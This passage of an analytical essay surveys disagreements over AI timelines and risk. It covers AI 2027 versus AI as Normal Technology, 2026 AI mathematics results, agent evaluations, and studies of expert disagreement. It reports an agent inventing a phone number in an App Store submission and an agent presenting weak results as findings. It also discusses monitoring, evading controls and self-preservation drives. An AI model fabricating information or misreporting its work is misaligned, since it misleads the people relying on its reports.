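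The row on alignment also covers a real dispute. In the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't even seem particularly hard. They would audit and monitor systems and limit what they can access. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures work on AI of roughly human ability, but it compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password will stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, so it is better to avoid having Mossad as an enemy. The two sides seem to disagree about safeguards mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

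The two sides agree on policy with fewer qualifications. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also want to keep today's AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.

### What they still disagreed about

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology still disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. Narayanan and Kapoor think it couldn't. In Asterisk, they call AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, and say that building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

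"AI as Normal Technology" compares AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The cars had to collect data on real roads, and engineers couldn't safely expand that driving much until the cars improved. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that progress was slow because the cars learn inefficiently from data, and it expects AI to become more efficient. The comparison with teenagers is somewhat unfair, since they have already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades.

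AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology disagree about how many real examples and experiments an AI will need to do an unfamiliar job well, even when the dispute is stated without the terms "AGI" and "feedback loop". The number of examples and the number of experiments are separate quantities, because an AI could learn from each example as well as any scientist and still have to wait two years for the result of a drug trial.

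The other remaining question is how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. Everyone who signed the essay thought that AI might match or beat experts on all the leading 2025 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They disagree about the size of the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work. *AI 2027* treats tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks don't measure what people take them to measure, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

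AI as Normal Technology gives few dates. When the AI 2027 side asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They write in their newsletter that such scenarios only make sense within the AI 2027 worldview. They also note that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026 were eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, had to guess at their timeline and arrived at 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution. It can fairly complain about the missing dates, because they make the forecast hard to prove wrong.

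The two sides even disagree about what their cruxes are. The AI Futures Project thinks the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the process behind the intelligence explosion that Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about, and expects it within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mention it in their essay, and they later explained that improving an AI's design cannot remove the obstacles outside the AI. But they grant in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so it is at least partly a crux for them too.

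In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and put to use within the next decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. If it isn't, AI 2027 will have been wrong about an outcome it treats as more likely than not. Both sides therefore know which event would decide between them, but they can't observe it until it is too late to prepare.

### A shared forecast and the mathematics of 2026

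All five also expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science". Readers can check the prediction about science before 2029, because AI is unlikely to lose an ability it already has in 2026.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the three had a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with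 AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved transformations, on a particular kind of infinite-dimensional space. It asks whether every such operator must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

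If mathematics counts as a science, the forecast failed more than two years early. Narayanan and Kapoor have a principled reason for excluding mathematics. Their essay says that AI learns quickly when it can practise in simulation, and that advancing scientific knowledge will probably require experiments on people and organizations. A proof checker gives immediate feedback, as a chess game does, so their theory predicts that mathematics would be among the first subjects AI masters. But the joint essay doesn't make an exception for mathematics, and the exception would be more convincing if it had been stated before the results came in.

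"Independently" is ambiguous too. People chose the 4,000 problems, and people at Anthropic confirmed the proof about subspaces. If independent discovery requires choosing the question, these results don't qualify. But a doctoral student who solves a famous problem suggested by a supervisor gets credit for the solution, even though other mathematicians check the proof. A model that gives a correct proof in response to a single prompt has had less help than most students.

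Without the two words, the forecast splits into at least two sentences.

1. An AI can settle an open problem that people have given it, without their help in finding the solution.
2. An AI can choose a question about the natural world, arrange the experiments and establish something new.

The first claim is true in 2026. The mathematical results don't settle the second, and all five authors could still be right about it in 2029.

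The fact that both sides accepted this forecast is not strong evidence for it. They had the same evidence from 2025, and a joint statement tends to contain sentences that nobody objected to strongly enough to remove. Both sides had reasons to accept this one, since Narayanan and Kapoor already expected slow progress and the AI 2027 forecasters had just moved their medians two to four years later.

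### Why new data may not settle it

The progress in mathematics probably favours *AI 2027* to some extent, since it treats current progress as a step towards strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this progress came in the subject where feedback is easiest to get. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warned of this sort of stalemate in *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on the July workshop, published two months after the joint essay. They found that participants kept talking past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds.

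Suppose writing code takes up 80% of the time in AI research, and AI learns to do it instantly. Research then takes a fifth as long, so it goes five times as fast. What happens next depends on the model:

- **Explosion:** faster research soon automates the other 20%, which makes research faster still, and AI ends up far more capable than people.
- **Fizzle:** AI goes on to automate more of the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that its abilities level off anyway.
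- **Amdahl's law:** AI can't do the other 20%, so research never goes more than five times as fast, however good the coding gets. (The name comes from a rule about speeding up one part of a computer system.)
- **Expanding pie:** researchers find that further progress calls for new kinds of work that AI can't do yet, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

An observer who saw only the fivefold increase couldn't tell which model was right. Toner and colleagues report that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress each have assumptions that explain away evidence against their view. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. As AI takes over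 more tasks, those who expect fast progress think the process is speeding up, while those who expect slow progress think AI is taking the easy tasks first and getting closer to a limit.

The report concludes that new data "may be insufficient" to resolve this, which is weaker than saying that no data could. It arranges research tasks on a ladder, which runs from engineering at the bottom through running experiments and having ideas to strategy and leadership at the top. How quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next would be some evidence about when it will reach the top. But the report identified no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and AI might not reach them until shortly before it can do everything. METR's November measurements at Anthropic don't fill this gap, since they mostly cover well-specified tasks.

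### An app, a week of work and an invented phone number

Kapoor, Narayanan and others have since started to test AI on messier work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The researchers give an agent one long real-world task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and read the logs, rather than scoring it automatically on hundreds of small tasks. Several people from the CSET workshop take part. Nobody who wrote *AI 2027* co-wrote the paper, so only one of the two sides is running the project, even though its name suggests a search for a shared crux.

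In the first test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review for the App Store. The app went on sale, but a person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

The test cost about $1,000. Developing the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before announcing it, because agents may soon be able to flood app stores with submissions.

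This was a much longer chore than booking a flight, and an agent nearly finished it alone in 2026. But the Paris forecast concerned reliability, and a single success shows only that an agent can do something, not how often it will. Kapoor and colleagues make this point too. The phone number illustrates the reliability problem. A human assistant who didn't know the number would have asked for it, but the agent filled in the form and carried on.

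### Can an agent do the research itself?

The same group then tested the rungs of the ladder for which CSET had found no benchmarks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 in credits for using the model, further credits for computing, and open access to the web. Those researchers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

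The agent did all the engineering without human help. Its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and the reviewers rejected both without hesitation. It did best on originality, where one paper scored 3 out of 4. It understood the questions and proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

The logs show that in both runs the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. It asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but it responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the study. It used less than half of its credits and stopped with hours to spare. It also ignored the length limit, so neither paper would have met the conference's formal rules. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the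 studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the first agent's software had caused the failures, and saw nearly all of them again.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and each had already spent months answering the question in a particular way, so they may have been harsh on other approaches. The scores are so low that this probably didn't change the verdicts. A bigger limitation is that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

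AI did much better in mathematics than in the shadow evaluations. It solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but months earlier it couldn't write an acceptable machine-learning paper with a week and a generous budget. In mathematics, someone else had stated the problem exactly and a computer could check the answer. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself what evidence would be good enough, and it made poor decisions. This fits the Amdahl's law model, in which AI speeds up engineering and people remain the bottleneck. It also fits an early stage of the explosion model, in which judgment is expected to be among the last abilities AI acquires.

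Repeating the test with newer models would help to separate the two. If agents' scores stayed as low while their coding kept improving, the AI Futures Project would have to explain why. If agents began to write papers that the original authors would accept, Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer count research judgment among the bottlenecks, but they would still expect regulation, slow institutions and the need for real-world data to hold back AI's effects. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that capable to find ways around those obstacles too.

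## Across hundreds of interviews, what do the two sides disagree about?

Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents from *AI 2027* needed a workshop and a jointly written essay to find out where they disagreed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to look for disagreements in the arguments of hundreds of people, some of whom have never spoken to each other. The study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features interviews with scientists, executives and writers that usually last two or three hours.

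Across hundreds of interviews, researchers found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, much less about values, and hardly at all about definitions. Taken at face value, this means verbal disputes are a small part of the argument. But the researchers' method could easily miss a verbal dispute or record it as something else.

### Turning interviews into premises

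The models first summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and its effects on people. They then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, and sorted the premises into five types.

| Type | What the premise states | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs (LeCun) |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (LeCun) |
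| Causal | What leads to what | Making AI better also makes it more controllable (LeCun) |
| Definitional | What a word covers, or what something amounts to | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is better than interaction with AI (Huberman) |

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also had to add any premise that a guest's argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has managed this. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise.

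Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs that came from the same person. They put the resulting 9,182 pairs through three tests.

1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the models discarded the pair. They found a real conflict in 7,526 pairs, or 82.0%.
2. Which premises conflict? The models looked for "divergences", meaning incompatible claims about the same proposition, one from each side.
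3. Which divergences are roots? A root divergence doesn't depend on any of the others. A derivative one would disappear if the two people settled the root it depends on.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun concluded on the podcast that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven divergences between them and classified three as roots:

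- **A forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to come in small steps, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with malicious people.
- **A causal claim:** LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance.
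- **A factual claim:** LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy again says that there would be no second chance.

The other four depend on the forecast. One is whether AI is better compared to LeCun's jet engines, which became safer as engineers improved them, or to Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build.

A root resembles a crux, but the test for it is weaker. LeCun and Yampolskiy could settle the first root and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the other two. Unlike Chalmers's check, the test for a root examines only how the divergences depend on each other.

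The first root also looks doubtful by the study's own rule, because both halves could be true together. AI could improve in small steps for twenty years and then start to modify itself. Even the two conclusions may be compatible. Most people would call flying safe, though nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash again. LeCun himself uses jet engines as an example. He seems to be asking whether engineers can make AI about as safe as other technologies, while Yampolskiy is asking for a permanent guarantee. Ana and Ben had the same trouble with the word "safe" when they argued about the town's water.

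The other two sources of disagreement are more clearly substantive. Both depend on whether anyone would be left to repair the damage after a serious failure. If not, Yampolskiy has good reason to demand more than a jet engine's safety record. LeCun can accept that reasoning and still deny that a rogue AI could do so much harm before other systems stopped it.

### What the roots were about

In 49 of the 7,526 conflicting pairs, the models couldn't find any particular premises that clashed. The first two columns of figures below give averages over the remaining 7,477 pairs. The last two are from a separate debate about whether AI companions are good for human relationships.

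| Type | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Companionship: premises | Companionship: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

The premise columns show how often each type would appear among the roots if conflicts fell on premises at random. On existential risk, forecasts appear among the roots more than twice as often as they would by chance, and facts about half as often. So the two sides make many claims about what AI is like today, but disagree about them less often than the number of claims would suggest.

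The 7,477 pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so a single odd conclusion can affect about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. With this method, the excess of causal roots was 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9, and the excess of forecasts was also clear. The small shortfall in definitional roots could easily be due to chance.

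Disagreements over values were fairly rare. One guest argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pandemic, because the machines might go on to do something interesting with the universe. Evidence about how AI systems behave would not change that guest's mind.

In the debate about companionship, by contrast, the models found a real conflict in only 25.7% of the 1,030 pairs. Koçak and colleagues take this as an early sign that the two sides often make claims about different things. Definitions made up a larger share of the roots than of the premises, but the difference was not statistically significant because the debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

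For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute figures like this, but he still thought real human interaction was preferable. Kuyda's argument includes a definition that Huberman might well have rejected, that true connection requires being "deeply seen and understood". But the models recorded all three of their divergences as evaluative.

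### Could the method detect a verbal dispute?

In the earlier example, two engineers disagree about whether AGI has arrived. If the models detected that the engineers meant different things by "AGI", they would classify the views as compatible and discard the pair. Otherwise, they would record a factual conflict. They would record a definitional conflict only if the engineers gave rival definitions or clearly relied on them. The method is therefore least likely to classify a dispute as definitional when it is purely verbal and neither person has noticed the difference in meaning.

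The models discarded 1,656 pairs about existential risk. Some may have been verbal disputes and others were probably about different subjects, but the published totals don't separate the two.

Guests also left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated. The models filled in unstated premises with ones that would make each argument coherent. This works well for the premise about bugs, because Yampolskiy's argument obviously depends on it, but less well for definitions, because several meanings of "AGI" or "control" could make the same argument coherent.

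The study's catalogue of arguments contains a likely example. Five optimistic guests argued that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI has no inherent drives such as self-preservation. Twelve pessimistic guests argued that a badly aligned superintelligence would displace humanity, often because it would adopt subgoals such as self-preservation. Both causal claims can be true, as LeCun and Russell's argument over self-preservation showed, but anyone who compared only their wording would record a causal divergence.

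A disagreement labelled causal can also depend partly on definitions. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion rests partly on a definitional premise, but the models labelled its conflict with LeCun's comparison with jet engines causal. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that some causal disputes about companionship similarly depend on what counts as a genuine relationship.

The models probably also made the opposite error, labeling some substantive disagreements as definitional. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims without testable hypotheses are speculation, not science, and that the case for existential risk makes such claims. Yudkowsky described how an AI might escape and improve itself. The models recorded a definitional divergence between them, but Yudkowsky could accept Andreessen's definition of science and deny that it rules out his argument. The models did classify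 this divergence as derivative of the question of whether the case for existential risk has testable content.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries of the interviews. Koçak and colleagues report no similar check on how the models classified the conflicts. When the models found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 84.6% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to show that causes and forecasts are common, but not that definitions account for only 4%. If one in ten of the roots classified as causal, forecast or factual really came from two senses of a word, the definitional share would roughly triple.

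### Tools and agents

LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, and Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find out what lies behind such a gap. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned.

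The two sides were tendencies rather than separate camps. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention.

Field's wording makes the clusters hard to interpret. Respondents had to say whether self-preservation drives will "spontaneously emerge". LeCun would presumably say no, even though he understood Russell's argument about the coffee robot. The survey can't show how many of those who disagreed were rejecting Russell's argument and how many the word "drives".

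Many of the respondents in Field's survey were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. In his abstract, Field incorrectly reports the 21% as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

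The evidence for this is weak. The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and it may arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's views, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, far more than knew the term well. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme.

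### What people think technology usually does

Forecasts about AI often rest on beliefs about earlier technologies. LeCun appeals to jet engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor to electricity. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that beliefs like these, more than technical knowledge, explain why some people expect AI to transform society and others don't. Their study interprets published arguments and doesn't measure anyone's opinions. It also leaves aside whether the transformation would be good or bad. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

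1. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or slow down?

The first disagreement is partly verbal, as Searle's argument about motivation was. Even if the word "intelligence" applies only to living things, a machine could still do everything that worries the advocates.

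The third question is substantive, but it can take a long time to answer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, thinks overall progress follows an S-curve and will level off too. Kurzweil has said they disagree only about how long it will take to level off.

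Early data can't easily show which forecaster is right, because exponential growth and an S-curve look nearly the same at first. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. If it instead follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and begins at almost the same rate, it reaches 31 after five years and about 506 after ten.

A belief about history can be tested once somebody draws a definite forecast from it, so Fisher and Severini seem too pessimistic in concluding that such questions "may never be fully answerable". In 2005, for example, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current US figure at about 92% and say it is still rising.

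They also describe the third question as a race between new ideas and new obstacles, which is close to what Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so research effort would have to double in that time to keep progress steady. Human researchers may not be able to keep that up for long, but AI could perhaps supply the extra effort for much longer.

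According to Fisher and Severini, people who expect AGI soon have to show that progress will continue at an exponential rate. Most advocates don't need to show that much, because their argument only requires progress to last until AI can overpower people, even if it levels off the following year.

### How much of this is about words?

The podcast study, Field's survey and Fisher and Severini's essay use very different methods, but all three trace much of the division to beliefs about how AI will develop and behave. Of the three, only the podcast study provides evidence about values. It found little conflict over them, as did a project in which skeptical and concerned forecasters worked together. It is therefore reasonable to think that most people who argue about existential risk would agree that extinction is bad but differ in what they expect to happen.

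The two sides may still mean different things by the same words. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows how much a question's wording can matter. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116. Sarma and colleagues also point out that someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. If those two had been guests on the podcast, the models might have recorded their forecasts as conflicting.

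The same review reports that people often disagree about timelines and risk even when they have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data. So better definitions would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

A better estimate would require applying the method of elimination to the podcast data. For each root, the models could use the rest of the interview to work out what the guest meant, rewrite both claims without the key word, and check whether the claims still conflict. Koçak and colleagues have published their prompts and their results for every pair, so others could try this. People would need to check a sample of the rewritten claims, because an error in interpreting what a guest meant by "control" would probably carry over into the new version.

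## Does double crux find the real disagreement?

Koçak and colleagues had language models search for the claims on which other people's conclusions depend. In double crux, two people do this for themselves. They look for a claim that they disagree about and that could change either one's mind about the main question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, developed the technique, and one of its instructors, Duncan Sabien, published a full description in 2016.

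### The procedure

Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference of degree, as when one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. The two define their terms and choose specific test cases. Instead of arguing about whether you should be more outgoing, they ask whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
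3. Look for double cruxes. Each person works out what would change their own mind, and they compare lists.
4. Check the result. Each imagines the claim settled one way and then the other, and asks whether they would really change their mind.
5. Repeat with the new claim, ideally until they reach a fact they can look up or an experiment they can run.

The second step of double crux partly serves the same purpose as the method of elimination, and Sabien notes that it sometimes makes a disagreement disappear. The chapter retells a story about Sherman Kent of the CIA, whose analysts had all agreed to call something a "serious possibility" in a report. Kent then discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. But Sabien only asks people to define a word, whereas Chalmers bans it. People who keep using the word can easily slip back into their old meanings.

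A double crux conversation can succeed without anyone changing their mind. Sabien counts it as a success if both people accept the same if-then statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. The two can then investigate whether uniforms prevent bullying. In the 2016 description, both people are also supposed to believe that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer. That assumption suits forecasts better than it suits the disputes Chalmers calls bedrock.

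### One claim or ten

Suppose A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and B at 1%, and they agree on what counts as a catastrophe and when it would have to happen by. After an hour they find claim C, that within ten years AI will be able to do AI research without human help.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that C is true | 70% | 3.2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if C is true | 42% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if C is false | 2% | 0.2% |
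| Overall chance of catastrophe | 30% | about 1% |

A's overall figure is 0.7 × 42% plus 0.3 × 2%, and B's is calculated the same way from B's numbers. C is a crux for both because each person's answer depends heavily on whether C is true.

To see how much of their 29-point gap is about C, we can let one of them adopt the other's probability for C and keep everything else. A would fall from 30% to 3.3%, closing 92% of the gap. B would rise from 1% to 17.6%, closing 57% of it. Most of the gap is about C in either case, but the exact share depends on who moves. (Forecasters have since scored cruxes with calculations of this general kind.)

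If C turned out to be true, A would say 42% and B 25%, so they would still disagree, but much less. Both should be keen to find out whether C is true, because A thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer will raise B's estimate to 25%, and B thinks there is a 97% chance that it will lower A's to 2%.

Suppose the same gap comes from ten separate considerations, such as how companies behave and how well safety research is going. A's odds of a catastrophe are 3 to 7 and B's are 1 to 99, so A's are about 42 times as high. Ten considerations can produce that difference if each multiplies the odds by about 1.45. If B completely persuaded A on one of them, A's estimate would fall only from 30% to 23%, and if A persuaded B on one, B's would rise only from 1% to 1.4%. A and B can therefore disagree this much without having a crux to find.

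### Are cruxes rare?

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in 2017 that most disagreements between thoughtful people are like the second case. He doubts that God exists, partly because of the argument from evil. If somebody refuted it, he would expect to stay fairly skeptical, because he has other reasons for doubt. A believer who came to accept the argument might likewise go on believing for other reasons. A double crux needs one claim to be decisive for both people, which is even rarer than a claim being decisive for one of them.

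Lewis gave an example from AI safety. He and Carl Shulman had a bet on whether MIRI was doing good research. If Lewis lost, he would think much better of MIRI, but if Shulman lost, he might still think well of it because of other evidence.

Lewis also proposed a check on whether people have found a true crux. Taken strictly, a crux must be true for the belief to be true, so nobody should be more confident in the belief than in the crux. Someone whose only objection to a tax rise is that it would cause a recession shouldn't be 90% sure that the rise is bad but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession. Lewis offered odds of 5 to 1 that more than a quarter of the cruxes people named would break this rule.

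The rule seems too strict for the way people use the word. Suppose someone thinks the tax rise is 60% likely to cause a recession, 87% likely to be bad if it does, and 45% likely to be bad if it doesn't. Overall, they think the tax rise is 70% likely to be bad. This breaks the rule, but learning that there would be no recession would still change their mind.

He thinks good philosophers have a better method. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view, and they start with the ones most likely to change someone's mind. They stop when reading a book would be a better use of the time. A reader of Sabien's chapter made a similar complaint after watching people with no medical training use double crux on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. The reader thought they should have opened a textbook instead of searching for a crux among things they already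 knew.

Eli Tyre, who taught double crux for CFAR, replied that cruxes are more common than Lewis supposes. Tyre has many independent reasons for believing that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them would become irrelevant if he learned that he was on the Moon. Two people may likewise agree on the evidence but disagree about which of it matters, because they make different background assumptions. He described someone who accepted every argument about the harm from global warming but saw no point in cutting emissions, because this person expected things to get so bad that only geoengineering would help.

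Tyre conceded, however, that the technique is hard to use and that most of the complete successes he could remember were between CFAR staff. He thought its main benefit was getting people to ask "what would change my mind?" in ordinary conversation, and he wasn't convinced that it was the best framework. Sabien defended it as a tool for beginners that could, in a few hours, make people perhaps a quarter as good at disagreeing as those lifelong philosophers.

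Tyre thinks double crux works best when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do, while Lewis had in mind questions that divide experts. Most arguments about AI risk are about questions that divide experts, so the technique may do little for the public debate even if it works well between colleagues.

### The evidence that it works

Sabien complained that critics ignored CFAR's experience with several hundred workshop participants. One of his colleagues then posted figures for 124 people who had tried double crux in pairs for about twenty minutes. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of their conversations at 8.1 out of 10 on average, against 7.6 for those who hadn't found one. The gap was twice as large between pairs who had easily found something to disagree about, who averaged 8.1, and pairs who hadn't, who averaged 7.1.

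Participants rated their own conversations right after the class, and there was no comparison group. Lewis objected that satisfaction is weak evidence, since alternative medicine has far more satisfied customers. The closest thing to a control was Sabien's report that teaching people double crux had worked, whereas telling them directly to adopt good habits of discussion had not.

The handbook chapter says that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", and nobody seems to have published a controlled test. Researchers could design a simple one by assigning pairs at random to double crux or to an equally friendly discussion, then checking whether each person could state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. Sabien said his support would drop drastically if, for example, most of the people who had valued the technique later found that it hadn't stuck.

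There are few public examples of double crux conversations. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), Sarah Constantin describes one she had with John Salvatier at a CFAR reunion. They disagreed about whether the community around CFAR was doing intellectual work worth preserving. Salvatier persuaded her that the informal early stage of creative work matters most. They then agreed that their double crux was whether projects like his, on how to think better, were making progress. He thought they were, but she hadn't seen convincing evidence, and they ended the conversation without settling the question.

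Lewis doubted that this was a double crux. One successful project might not have changed Constantin's mind about the whole community, and Salvatier could have given up on his project and still valued the community. Constantin thought the method was much better than a debate.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment, 2021

In September 2021, Nate Soares of MIRI moderated a chat between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, about how hard it will be to align advanced AI. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. They didn't follow Sabien's steps, but all three participants explicitly looked for cruxes.

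Yudkowsky argued that once a few groups can build AGI, they will have between three months and two years before others build versions that destroy the world. He said somebody would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to prevent this. His stand-in example was releasing tiny machines to melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on, though he said he wasn't planning to do that. Ngo suggested using the AI to do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do that would already be extremely dangerous, and Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him.

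Ngo and Yudkowsky had an underlying disagreement about whether an AI could be brilliant at science without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo thought it could understand the world much better than people do while being far less "agentic", a word he admitted was underspecified. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars superbly but can't drive blue ones. Because he thought his usual terms had confused people, he instead described the dangerous ability as a search for whatever will produce a high-scoring result. The new wording didn't help much, and three days later he said that people would probably need homework exercises to see what he meant.

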